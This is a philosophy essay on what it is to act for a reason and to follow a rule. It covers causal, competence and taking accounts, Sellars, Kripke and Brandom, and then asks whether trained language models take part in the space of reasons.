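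Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Some deviant chains are fairly easy to exclude. Suppose a gunman misses his victim, but the noise of the shot frightens some wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. We could say that the gunman did not kill him intentionally because events did not follow the gunman's plan. That doesn't help with the climber, because nothing unexpected happened between his hands and the rope. Requiring a further mental state, such as a desire to loosen his hold, doesn't help either, since that desire could have unnerved him too. Davidson despaired of spelling out what "the right way" is, although he continued to believe that reasons are causes.

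The climber example also shows that finding the cause of a movement does not establish that the person acted for a reason. A representation of a fact that favoured letting go produced his movement, so he was responding to a reason in the sense introduced earlier, but he did not act for that reason.

### The competence account

Some philosophers explain the right way by comparing actions with the behaviour of fragile or soluble things. Ernest Sosa imagines a fragile vase that falls to the floor. A demon who hates it when fragile things hit hard surfaces zaps the vase on impact, and it shatters. The demon would have spared a sturdy vase, so this one shattered because it was fragile. But the shattering did not manifest the vase's fragility, as it would have if the floor had broken the vase. Similarly, the climber's desire caused him to let go, but in letting go he did not exercise his ability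 to do what he wants.

Susanne Mantel develops this idea in *Determined by Reasons* (2018). Suppose Agnes promised to make breakfast and is now buttering toast. On Mantel's account, she butters it for the reason that she promised if the promise is a normative reason to do so, she believes that she made it, and her action manifests a competence to do what reasons of that kind favour. To have this competence, Agnes must be able to form accurate beliefs about things like promises, be motivated to do what they favour, and carry it out. The climber does not manifest such a competence, because his grip slips from nerves and not from an ability to carry out what he is motivated to do.

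Blake-Turner describes a disposition of this kind by comparing two people who have each drafted a scathing reply to an irritating email. Aidan sends his because it will feel good to tell the other person off. Diana doesn't intend to send hers, but the thought of how good it would feel makes her finger tremble and click the send button. Only Aidan treats the satisfaction as a reason. He would mention it if asked why he sent the email, and he probably wouldn't have sent the email if he had learned that nobody would read it.

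Mantel wants to explain what it is to act for a good reason, which she thinks takes more than acting for a reason that happens to be good. Lord and Sylvan, in *Prime Time (for the Basing Relation)*, defend the same distinction for beliefs by comparing them with perception. Someone may hallucinate that a house is on fire when it really is on fire. His experience matches the facts only by coincidence, so he doesn't see the fire. Lord and Sylvan think that a person's reason for believing something can also match a good reason by coincidence.

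John Turri published a case of this kind in 2010. Two jurors hear strong evidence that a man is guilty, and both conclude from it that he is. One sees that the evidence supports the verdict. The other thinks it makes his guilt likely only because of her reading of tea leaves. Both base their belief on good evidence, but the quality of the evidence doesn't explain why the second juror was persuaded, since she would have trusted the tea leaves about worthless evidence too. On Lord and Sylvan's view, someone believes something for a good reason only if it is her reason because it is good.

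A reviewer for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* doubts that the quality of a reason makes any difference to what happens when people act on it. If Paul is hungry, one person may give him food for that reason, while another may eat a sandwich in front of him for the same reason, to make him suffer more. The reviewer sees no need to posit two kinds of reason. Both people act on the same fact, but Paul's hunger counts in favour of feeding him and not of tormenting him, so only one of them does what the fact favours. The example also does not remove the difference between the jurors, who believe the same thing on the same evidence.

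The same reviewer asks whether someone could act for a certain kind of reason just once, with no disposition to do it again. Mantel replies that such a person may have the disposition even though stronger ones nearly always suppress it. The reviewer thinks it quite possible that there is no hidden disposition. In that case, a defender of the competence account might claim only that the person has a short-lived one. If someone helps a stranger once in her life, it may still be true at that moment that she would have walked on if the stranger had not needed help. If even that were false, it would be hard to tell her good deed from a fluke.

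Another worry is that the competence account doesn't explain much. Saying that opium has a power to make people sleepy doesn't explain why it does so, and the reviewer thinks that a disposition to respond properly to reasons is similarly close to what it should explain. Blake-Turner adds that we may have to know which causal chains are deviant before we can tell whether an action manifests a disposition or merely accords with it. One reply is that we already draw this distinction for vases, so deviant actions are a special case of something familiar. Mantel's three parts do add some information, because they identify separate ways an agent can fail.

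### The taking account

Kant wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but that only a rational being can act according to its representation of laws. A stone falls according to the law of gravity without representing that law, whereas a person can keep a promise because she thinks promises ought to be kept.

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, used conditioning to argue for a similar view in 1997. She imagines a man conditioned to put a coin in the object in front of him whenever he wants a drink and believes that the object is a pencil sharpener. His belief and desire cause the action, but the action makes no sense in light of them. Korsgaard argues that he would be no more rational if he had instead been conditioned to put coins in drinks machines, because he would still not be acting on his own grasp of how the belief, the desire and the action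 fit together.

Korsgaard concludes that a person acts for a reason only if they recognise a consideration as a reason and this recognition moves them to act. Otherwise, she thinks, beliefs and desires merely operate inside the person, whom we could not properly hold answerable for the result.

In 2014, Paul Boghossian defended a related condition on inference, which he calls the taking condition. A person infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it because of that. His example is a habitually depressed man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought regularly causes the second, but according to Boghossian the man isn't making an inference, because he doesn't take the first thought to support the second.

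These cases show that a regular connection between mental states, even a sensible one, is not enough for reasoning. They don't show that only recognition could supply what is missing. A competence theorist would point out that a man with a single conditioned habit will keep putting coins in a drinks machine he knows is broken. If he stopped when the machine was broken, looked for a tap instead, and kept his coins when the water was free, it would be much less clear that he was merely conditioned.

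### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue in 1895 that causes trouble for the taking account. Achilles and a tortoise discuss a simple argument from Euclid:

A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

B. The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Z. The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still not Z. It points out that Achilles now needs D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The tortoise can accept any number of such statements without drawing the conclusion, because accepting a statement about what follows is different from drawing the inference.

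Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing that they do. This belief seems to be one more premise, like C, and the thinker would have to take it, together with the others, to support the conclusion. Peter Railton raised a similar problem for Korsgaard in 2004. Suppose a woman wants more satisfying work, believes that a new job would provide it, and so looks for one. If her belief and desire could simply happen to her, as Korsgaard fears, then so could her judgement that they give her a reason. To make the judgement her own, she would need to recognise a reason for making it, and so on without end.

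Korsgaard tries to stop the regress of reasons with principles that anyone who acts must be following, such as taking the means to one's ends. She compares these principles to the standards of an activity like swimming. Someone flailing in a pool is swimming badly, rather than doing something else, because he is trying to get through the water. Similarly, she thinks, anyone who acts is already trying to take the means to their ends and needs no further reason to do so.

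But following such a principle may also require the agent to recognise that her action accords with it, in which case the regress continues. If it doesn't, people can actively guide themselves by a principle without this recognition, and it is unclear why they could not be guided by an ordinary reason without it.

One response is to deny that taking a consideration to be a reason is a separate step that comes before acting on it. Ram Neta defends such a view in *The Basing Relation* (2019). As Blake-Turner explains it, the agent represents a consideration as justifying what she does, but she can be in this state only if she is manifesting a disposition to be guided by that consideration. Recognising the reason therefore already involves being moved by it. Boghossian has suggested that following a rule may be basic, in that we cannot explain it in terms of anything simpler.

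Carroll's regress defeats any version of the taking account on which the agent must form a belief about her reasons and then apply it, but it does not defeat Neta's version. However, once taking something as a reason essentially involves being disposed to be guided by it, the taking account is much closer to the competence account. The remaining difference is whether the agent must represent the reason as a reason.

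### Whether the taking account asks too much

Small children seem to do things for reasons before they have the concept of a reason, and adults often act too fast to think about what justifies their actions. Julia Markovits describes a driver who brakes automatically when a child runs into the road, and says the driver is not motivated by concern for the child. Paakkunainen (2017), in *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?*, replies that people can be acting on a reason when they respond this quickly. The two philosophers may be talking about different reasons, since the driver could brake for the reason that a child ran into the road without thinking about the child's welfare.

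Defenders of the taking account can say that the recognition is implicit. The driver need not tell herself that the child is a reason to brake, just as a fluent speaker need not recite rules of grammar. Lord and Sylvan suggest a larger concession: replacing the requirement to represent something as a reason with a requirement to *treat* it as one, which consists in having the right dispositions. Critics answer that somebody could have all these dispositions and still find her own behaviour unintelligible, like the man described earlier who turns on radios but sees nothing good about doing so.

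Paakkunainen describes how someone might weigh reasons without having any beliefs about reasons as such. Suppose you have promised to do something and then discover that you can't do it. You will probably still prefer to keep the promise if it turns out to be possible. If you discover instead that keeping the promise would be disastrous, and you are thinking well, you will lose even that conditional preference. In both cases you don't do what you promised, but the way your preferences change shows whether you have registered an obstacle or a stronger reason against keeping the promise. We could look for this difference in an agent who had no word for "reason".

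### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. His conscience troubles him, and he sets out to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong out of weakness.

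Nomy Arpaly argued in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves moral praise. On her reading, talking with Jim has made Huck see him as a person much like himself. Huck protects Jim for that reason, which is also what makes protecting him right, although Huck would never put it that way. If he had lied on a whim, or because he disliked the men, he would deserve no such praise.

Markovits argued in 2010 that an action has moral worth when the agent's motivating reasons match the reasons that make it right, whether or not the agent believes that it is right. Errol Lord likewise argues in *On The Intellectual Conditions for Responsibility* (2017) against theories on which people act for the right reasons only if they use, or could use, certain normative concepts.

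Paulina Sliwa disagreed in 2016, arguing that an action has moral worth only if the agent knows that it is right and does it out of concern to do what is right. Part of the case for such a view is that good motives can lead to right actions by luck. Barbara Herman had earlier imagined a kind person who helps someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum. The same kindness that makes him help a stranded traveller has now made him help a thief. If Huck's sympathy is like this, it led him to do the right thing only by luck.

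Whether Huck's sympathy is like that depends on what he would have done in other cases, such as whether he would have lied as readily to protect a likeable murderer. Arpaly's interpretation is more convincing if his wish to protect Jim depends on Jim being an innocent person in danger. A competence theorist can count that kind of sensitivity in Huck's favour without attributing any moral knowledge to him. Mantel's account is compatible with this, because it holds that people can act for good reasons either through beliefs about what they ought to do or without them.

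Huck's case is a weaker counterexample to the taking account than it may seem. Huck believes that he ought, all things considered, to turn Jim in, but he can still treat Jim's trust as counting in favour of protecting him. Similarly, someone firmly resolved not to tell an embarrassing joke can see that its being funny is a reason to tell it. Huck's case does refute the idea that people can act for a good reason only by first concluding that they ought to do what it favours.

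Whether someone acts for a reason is also a separate question from whether he deserves credit. In his review of Mantel's book, Clayton Littlejohn imagines a shopkeeper who has trained himself to do whatever he thinks reasons favour because he wants to appear virtuous. Even if he does this very reliably, we might not think well of him. Littlejohn also thinks people can deserve credit without acting for a good reason in Mantel's sense, for instance when they act on a slim chance rather than on a belief. Sliwa could therefore deny that Huck's lie has moral worth but still agree that he told it for the reason that Jim was in danger.

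### Animals as a test

An account of acting for a reason that excludes every creature without language may cover only what articulate adults do, while one broad enough to include bacteria probably fails to distinguish reasons from mere causes. Most of the disagreement is about animals between these extremes.

Mark Okrent contrasts a Kantian view with an Aristotelian one in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*. An iron bar rusts in response to moisture more reliably than a lion responds to a buffalo. But what the lion does depends on whether she is hunting and where she perceives the buffalo to be. If it is upwind of her, she crouches in the grass, which helps her catch it. If she isn't hungry or doesn't notice the buffalo, she doesn't crouch. Okrent thinks the lion hides for a reason of her own, and need not recognise that she has it. He thinks plants and wasps also act towards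 goals, but not for reasons, because they cannot adjust flexibly to new conditions or correct their mistakes.

In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley proposes two conditions for an animal to have reasons of its own. One is that its actions depend on its aims and perceptions together, so that it can pursue the same end by different means or use the same means for different ends. Conditioned salivation fails this condition, since dogs keep salivating even when doing so makes them lose their food. Lever pressing by rats meets it much better.

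Hurley's other condition is that the animal can make mistakes, so there must be a difference between choosing the wrong means to one end and choosing the right means to another. A thermostat combines its target with the current temperature, but its dispositions alone don't determine whether it is pursuing one target mistakenly or another successfully. Hurley suggests that animals can make mistakes because they have more complex forms of control and because evolution has given their capacities functions, which they can fail to perform. She admits that her case is not conclusive, but points out that it is just as hard to say what makes a human mistaken about a rule, so the problem is not special to animals.

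An animal that meets both conditions may do so only in some settings, which Hurley calls islands of practical rationality. Her main example is Sheba, a chimpanzee studied by Sarah Boysen. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, the sweets in it went to another chimpanzee, and she got those in the other dish. She kept pointing to the larger amount. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to use. Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number, and so got more sweets. When the real sweets were put back, she again chose the larger amount.

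One explanation is that Sheba understood the rule all along but couldn't resist pointing at a big pile of sweets. If so, chimpanzees should find it especially hard to choose well between a dish of sweets and a dish with a numeral, because only the sweets are tempting. In a later experiment, three of five chimpanzees did as well with these mixed pairs as with numerals alone. Hurley takes this as evidence that the symbols gave them access to a reason they could not otherwise use, though she says further work is needed to separate the explanations.

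People, too, sometimes reason well only in certain settings. In Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people must say which to turn over to test the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but more than nine in ten people get it wrong. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that people do much better when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, because they are then looking for cheats. If acting for a reason required reasoning equally well in every setting, most people would not qualify either.

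*Practical Animal Reasoning* (Niederl 2021) sets out and extends Hans-Johann Glock's argument that some animals act for reasons. These animals can respond to the same stimulus in different ways, and their beliefs can vary independently of their desires. A pig seeks out mud when it wants to wallow, whereas a frog, in a standard philosophical example, snaps at any small dark spot, hungry or not. The pig therefore acts on its own goals in the light of the facts as it perceives them. Glock holds that reasons are facts, so he concludes that the pig acts in the light of reasons.

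Some philosophers argue that acting in the light of reasons requires reflecting on them, which takes the concept of a reason and therefore language. Glock grants that reflecting on reasons as reasons depends on language, but he denies that acting on them does. He argues that nobody could learn to reflect on her reasons unless she already had some. Niederl goes further, arguing that some animals can think of reasons as reasons without language. Glock's weaker claim is easier to defend, but it does not meet the taking account's requirement that an agent treat its reason as counting in favour of the action. Mud may be a reason for a pig to go somewhere, and the pig may represent the mud, without treating it as counting in favour of going there.

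Fred Adams and Rebecca Garrison argued in 2013 that a system is cognitive only if it can act for reasons of its own. They excluded bacteria, slime moulds, plants and a robot that collected drinks cans. A chemical explanation of how a bacterium swims towards food need not mention anything the bacterium represents. Human movements have chemical explanations too, but Adams and Garrison argued that a full explanation of them must also mention what our internal states represent about the world.

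Elpidorou, in *Reasoning about the Mark of the Cognitive*, objects that they assume what they set out to prove. In his view, they show at most that bacteria do not act for reasons, which makes bacteria non-cognitive only if cognition requires acting for reasons. He also cites DF, a patient with brain damage from carbon monoxide, who could not say at what angle a slot was set or show it by adjusting another slot. Yet when researchers asked her to post a card through the slot, she easily turned it to the right angle. Elpidorou argues that she had no belief about the angle that could explain her success, but that her behaviour was still cognitive.

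DF posted the card because the researchers had asked her to, so she acted for a reason. Information about the slot's angle guided her hand, but the angle does not seem to have been one of her reasons for turning it as she did. An agent can therefore use information to guide her behaviour without having it as a reason, even while she is acting for a reason.

### What the accounts require of any system

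On the causal account, a system acts for a reason only if it has a state that functions as a favourable attitude and a state that represents the action as of the favoured kind, and the two cause the action in a suitable way. An investigator would have to change each state and see whether the action changes. She would also have to rule out causal routes like the climber's, in which a state's content matters only because it sets off a disturbance.

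A competence theorist would want to know much more about what the system does in other circumstances. The system must be able to detect a family of reasons, be moved by them and carry out what they favour. A single success is therefore weak evidence, and a failure may be due to the lack of just one of these abilities. The useful tests are cases where an agent like the juror with the tea leaves would go wrong. The range the competence must cover is partly a matter of choice. If Hurley is right about islands of rationality, a system could act for reasons in one setting but not in another that looks very similar to us.

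On the taking account, the system must also treat the consideration as counting in favour of what it does. We would expect it to stop relying on a consideration that turns out to be false or irrelevant, but to keep giving weight to one that a stronger reason outweighs. For example, someone who has to break a promise to prevent a disaster may still apologise or try to make up for it. Philosophers who think that taking consists in such dispositions would need no further evidence. Those who side with Korsgaard would also want the system to recognise the consideration as a reason and to act because of that recognition.

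Hurley does not include consciousness among these requirements, and she explicitly allows that an unconscious reason can be an agent's own. She also holds that quite different internal mechanisms could produce the same rational capacities, so a system would not have to work like a human brain to meet her requirements.

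## Following a rule and merely behaving in line with one

Kant contrasted a stone that falls according to a law with a person who acts on her understanding of one. Speaking a language fits neither description. English speakers say "two mice", and they will correct a child who says "two mouses", but hardly anyone thinks of a rule while speaking. If people can follow rules without consulting them, perhaps a trained network can too, though its behaviour may only match the rules.

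Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work framed the modern discussion of rule-following. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, a rule in his sense meets two conditions: our grasp of it can help explain what we do, and what we do can accord with it or fail to. A planet in its orbit does not follow a rule in this sense, because it grasps nothing and cannot make a mistake.

### Sellars's dilemma

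In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described a problem with the seemingly natural view that children learn a language by learning to obey rules for using words. To obey a rule, one must understand it, and a stated rule is itself in language. A child who learned the word "red" by obeying the rule "Call red things 'red'" would already have to understand that sentence. She would need more rules for the words in it, and so on without end, much as Carroll's tortoise always needs another premise.

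The alternative is to say that speakers merely conform to rules, meaning that the rules describe regularities in their behaviour. This requires no understanding, but it makes mistakes impossible to define. Suppose a man who has always called tomatoes and cherries "red" one day calls a lime "red". We would say he has made a mistake. But if his rule is whatever regularity describes his behaviour, then his rule is to call tomatoes, cherries and that lime "red", and he has conformed to it.

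Sellars thought there was a third possibility, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. *Meaning as Functional Classification* (Sellars, 1974) defines this as behaviour that shows a pattern because tendencies that fit the pattern were reinforced and tendencies that did not were extinguished. Nobody needs to intend the pattern. His example is the dance honeybees use to direct one another to food. No bee has the pattern in mind, but the dance fits it because natural selection favoured bees that danced accurately. A bee that points the others in the wrong direction has therefore made a mistake, which a falling stone cannot do.

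### Trainers who know the rule

Parents do the selecting for children, and Sellars explains how by distinguishing two kinds of rule. An ought-to-do rule tells an agent what to do, such as keep a promise. An ought-to-be rule says how things should be, and the thing it applies to need not understand it. Akagi (2009), in *Sellars on Functionalism and Normativity*, gives Sellars's examples that clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour and that one ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved. Clocks do not act, and nobody can feel sympathy just by deciding to, but a clock or a person can still fall short of these standards. Akagi explains that some rules of language must be ought-to-be rules, or the regress would return.

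Parents think that their child ought to respond to red things with "red", and conclude that they ought to encourage her when she does and correct her when she doesn't. The child conforms to the first rule, an ought-to-be, because her parents obey the second, an ought-to-do. Since her parents had the first rule in mind, it helps explain her behaviour before she grasps it. The first speakers had no such parents, so something more like the natural selection that produced the bees' dance would presumably have to explain their conformity.

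Sellars describes three kinds of pattern that a speaker must acquire. The first leads from the world into language, as when someone sees a penny and says "Here is a penny". The second leads from sentence to sentence, as in valid inference. The third leads from language to action, as when someone says "I will now raise my hand" and raises it. He adds that most of these rules are constraints. A speaker who has learned "not" avoids saying "It is raining and it is not raining", but she doesn't have to talk about the weather.

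Eventually the child learns to talk about talk. She can then criticise what she and other people say, and even propose new standards. Her inferences are still not acts of obeying rules. Sellars compares two people who both go from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men". Jones infers the second sentence from the first. Smith reasons that if he is entitled to the first he is entitled to the second, and then states each in turn. Smith has not inferred the second sentence from the first, because his reasoning is about what he may say. Sellars thinks that we never decide to perceive or infer. Someone can decide to look in the next room, for example, but not to take it that there is a burglar there.

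This gives Sellars an answer to Carroll's regress, since a person can infer without first applying a rule of inference. It is less clear how much this explains, and Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly says what the moves and transitions in language are. The objection matters for machines because showing that a language model produces one sentence after another is much easier than saying what more it would have to do for the second sentence to count as an inference from the first.

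### Parents and reward models

The later stages of training a language model resemble Sellars's story quite closely. Suppose the developers of the office assistant described earlier want it to keep confidences. They think that the assistant ought to withhold what people tell it in confidence, and conclude that they ought to train it in ways likely to bring this about. People who understand confidences will rank a polite refusal above a leaked diagnosis, and those rankings train the second network that supplies the scores, known as a reward model. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, set out the usual measure of its error, which for one pair of responses is

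error = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_other)

Here r is the score that the reward model gives a response, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The error is about 0.31 if the refusal scores one point more than the leak, 0.05 if it scores three points more, and 1.31 if it scores one point less. The developers adjust the assistant towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. As they do, refusals to pass on confidences become more likely and leaks rarer, which is the selective reinforcement and extinction that Sellars had in mind.

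Parents know the rule they are teaching a child, but the reward model used to train the assistant was itself trained to match people's preferences, and may not represent what it means to tell someone something in confidence. The rule still helps explain the assistant's refusals, but only to the extent that it shaped people's rankings of responses. If people ranked refusals highly because they were courteous, the training selected for courtesy, whatever rule the developers had written down.

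Sellars's account fits the prediction stage less well. The people who wrote the training text were mostly following rules of grammar and reasoning, but training on prediction rewards a network for matching the text, including its mistakes. If people often commit a certain fallacy, the network reduces its error by predicting the fallacy where they commit it, whereas a parent who notices a child committing it will try to stop it.

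As for the last stage of Sellars's story, language models can already find mistakes in other people's arguments and in their own earlier answers, and developers use models to grade other models' responses during training. On Sellars's account, training produced the human critic's abilities too, and her inferences remain pattern-governed. So even if models criticise only because they were trained to, the fact that a response comes from training is not enough to show that whoever gives it has no grasp of the rule.

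Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, thinks that training a language model differs in kind from training a child. When parents correct a child, they treat her as having committed herself to something and as answerable for it. Feedback to a language model, on his view, only changes which words it is likely to produce. The contrast is less sharp at the beginning of a child's training. Sellars says that we call a small child's first utterances words only "by courtesy and anticipation", so her parents treat her as a speaker before she is one. Their treatment may help make her a speaker, but if so, we need to know why similar treatment could not do the same for a machine.

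### Addition and quaddition

Training consists of a finite number of examples, while a rule covers cases that nobody has yet met. In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke published an interpretation of Wittgenstein that makes this into a puzzle about meaning. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes a "bizarre" sceptic who asks how you know that the answer isn't 5. Perhaps by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a function that Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes as follows:

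x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. You cannot reply that you gave yourself instructions about 68 + 57, because you had never thought about it. It doesn't help to say that you learned to add by counting out two heaps and then counting them together, because the sceptic will ask how you know that by "count" you didn't mean some equally strange operation that agrees with counting only for small heaps.

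A more promising reply is that you were already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, this is one of the two most discussed replies. Kripke answered that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry when adding long columns of figures, the dispositional reply seems to imply that he means a function other than addition and is computing it correctly. In *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*, Guardo identifies a broader point behind Kripke's answer, which is that a disposition is a fact about what someone would say, whereas meaning determines what they ought to say. Guardo also complains that neither Kripke nor his followers have fully spelled out this argument.

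The other much-discussed reply is that meaning addition by "plus" is a fact we cannot explain in terms of anything simpler. This answers the sceptic's argument but gives us little help in determining whether a machine means addition.

The solution that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact about the individual. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we say that someone means addition by "plus" when their answers agree with those of a community of speakers, who can correct a person who answers 5. *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that Kripke endorsed neither the sceptical argument nor this solution, and presented both as Wittgenstein's thought "as it struck Kripke". The sceptic could still ask whether everyone has been quadding, since the whole community has done only finitely many sums.

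Suppose engineers train a neural network on sums of numbers below 57 and then give it 68 + 57. Its weights determine its answer. If it answers 5, nothing in its training examples shows that the answer is wrong, just as an assistant's examples may not distinguish confided information from medical information. To call the answer a mistake, we have to refer to what the engineers wanted the network to compute, or to what people mean by "+".

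*Asymmetric Communication* uses Kripke to argue that no fact about an isolated system determines whether it is following a rule. If so, the same is true of an isolated person, and the argument gives us no special reason to doubt that machines follow rules. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, people count as members of the community of adders if their answers agree with other members' answers often enough, and language models meet that test for ordinary sums. Anyone who wants to exclude them therefore needs a stricter account of community membership.

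### The parrot and the speaker

Robert Brandom developed Sellars's ideas into a general theory of language. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Even if the parrot is as reliable as any person, Brandom denies that it has the concept of red. In a passage quoted in O'Shea's *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition* (2018), he explains that the parrot does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" or as implying "That's coloured". On Brandom's view, called inferentialism, to understand a claim one must know in practice what follows from it and what it follows from.

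The inferences do not have to be formally valid. One example is the inference from "this is made of copper" to "this conducts electricity". Someone who sees no connection between the two has an incomplete grasp of "copper". Inferences can also lead to action. Brandom describes a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire. If she isn't about to grab her favourite toy and run, she doesn't fully understand what she has said.

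The redness of a tomato counts in favour of saying that it is red, so a parrot that squawks "red" when it sees one tracks a normative reason. It may squawk because of an internal representation of the colour. But it does not treat the colour as justifying the squawk, and has no idea that the squawk could need justifying.

A language model trained only on text is almost the opposite of the parrot. It can generate the statements that scarlet things are red and that red things are not green, but it has had no visual input. In Sellars's terms, it has the patterns that lead from one sentence to another but lacks those that connect language to perception and action. Many current models also take in images and operate software, which gives them some patterns of all three kinds. Comparing these models to the parrot therefore requires a basis other than missing inferences.

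### Commitment, entitlement and keeping score

In 1956 Sellars wrote that when we call a state knowledge, we are giving it a place in what he called the space of reasons, not describing it. In that space people justify, or can justify, their claims. Brandom turned this into an account of conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who makes a claim undertakes a *commitment*, which means she can be asked to defend the claim and has to accept what follows from it. She has an *entitlement* to the claim if she can defend it or refer the challenge to someone who can. Each participant keeps track of what everyone, including himself, is committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*.

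Suppose Ana tells her colleagues that the meeting room is free at three. She is now committed to the claim that nobody has booked it, and if someone challenges her, she can say that she checked the calendar. Ben takes her word for it and invites a visitor for three o'clock. If the visitor asks how he knows the room is free, Ben can refer the question to Ana. But Carla has just booked the room. She counts Ana as still committed to the claim but not entitled to it, and she doesn't count Ben as entitled to it either. When Carla mentions her booking, Ana ought to withdraw her claim. If she keeps telling people that the room is free, her colleagues will stop relying on her.

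On this account, taking something as a reason means treating it as giving one an entitlement that others may challenge. This requires no silent judgement that "this is a reason", so it avoids one source of Carroll's regress. But it makes reasons depend on social life. Brandom argues that people cannot confer statuses such as entitlement on themselves. I may think I am a good chess player, but whether I count as one depends on players whose judgement I recognise, and if they disagree, I ought to reconsider.

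Sellars and Brandom differ over what someone must know about herself to make an observation. Sellars thinks that a person who reports that an apple is red must have some grasp of her own reliability about colours. According to O'Shea, Brandom allows somebody else to vouch for her reliability. This condition is less demanding, but Brandom still excludes parrots, which also lack the relevant inferences.

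### Whether language models have a place in the space of reasons

Sellars's own theory allows for the possibility that a machine's symbols have meaning. In a 1960 essay he imagined "anthropoid robots of the future" that record their observations, inferences and intentions on tape. As Akagi explains, Sellars held that a mark on the tape could "picture" lightning simply through its causal connections with lightning and the rest of the machine. To *mean* lightning, the mark would have to play the same role in the robot's system as the word "lightning" plays in ours. Akagi adds that we might want to say that marks in a sufficiently sophisticated robot do this.

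Several recent writers deny that language models have reached this point. Sambrotta accepts that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when users press them, but he thinks they only simulate assertion, because they have learned only which words tend to follow which. That conclusion does not follow from how they were trained, since a network might predict which words follow "copper" by learning that copper conducts electricity. Sambrotta also says that behaviour alone could never establish that a system understands. If so, his denial needs either evidence from inside the network that it lacks the relevant inferences or a reason unrelated to what the network has learned.

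He does have a ground of the latter kind, since he also says models lack the *status* of participants who can be committed and held to account. He classes their outputs as "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but commit nobody to anything. He denies that a chatbot makes assertions on behalf of someone else, as a spokesman does, because in ordinary use no identifiable person stands behind what it says.

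Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines cannot assert anything because they cannot be responsible for anything. Following Brandom, they hold that to assert something is to take responsibility for it. They therefore liken machines' outputs to the parrot's squawks. They think that only something capable of remorse can be responsible. We tell remorse from mere irritation by people's faces, voices and bodies, they argue, and it makes no sense to look for that difference in something like a filing cabinet. They add that readers who deny machines responsibility on other grounds should accept the same conclusion about assertion.

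They acknowledge that ChatGPT could already report that red things are coloured and cannot also be green. But they write that it cannot stop when a light turns red, or be held responsible if it fails to. The first point is now much weaker, because driverless cars stop at red lights, and a language model connected to a company's payment system can report that an invoice is fraudulent and then cancel the payment. The argument therefore depends on the claim that ChatGPT cannot be held responsible.

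It also proves less than Sparrow and Flenady suggest. They say that a machine's outputs, in themselves, give us no reason to believe anything until a person vouches for them. But if a reliable thermometer reads ten below zero, that is a reason to believe it is cold, whether or not anyone has vouched for the thermometer. Brandom himself allows us to infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby. Without a person, we lack testimony, in which we can ask the speaker to defend the claim and blame them if it was careless. When a hospital relies on a diagnostic system, it matters that someone is answerable for the diagnosis, even if the system is rarely wrong.

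*Asymmetric Communication* goes furthest in separating the issue from what machines can do. It describes conversation with a language model as one-sided in three respects: only people decide whether an output is correct, only people are accountable for acting on it, and an output has no standing until somebody takes it up. More capable models would not change this, though their fluency would make it easier to forget. Some models can report on their own internal states with limited accuracy, but the paper treats this as irrelevant too. The test for undertaking a commitment is "not behavioral but positional". Whoever undertakes one must occupy a position in which others can challenge and sanction them, and in which losing an entitlement has consequences. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position.

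Marchettoni (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same theory in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, arguing that any system able to offer reasons and to ask others for theirs has a place in that space. Marchettoni denies that the extreme complexity of deep neural networks rules this out. That seems right, since we ask a colleague for her reasons even though we know very little about how her brain produces her answers.

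Arai and Tsugawa argue, more modestly, that inferentialism explains how language models produce meaningful text better than theories on which words get their meaning by representing the world. They favor it partly because it does not require deciding whether models have minds or intentions. One can agree that a model's sentences have inferential roles and still deny that the model is committed to their content.

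### A missing ability or a missing standing

Part of this disagreement comes from confusing two grounds for denying that language models are participants. One is that they cannot do something participants must be able to do. The other is that nobody has given them the standing of a participant. Either can be true without the other. In the America of *Huckleberry Finn*, courts in the slave states generally barred Black people from testifying against white people, though Jim could give and assess reasons as well as anyone in the courtroom. Denying him that standing was wrong, and it was no evidence about his abilities. Conversely, a baby who inherits a throne has authority long before she can exercise it.

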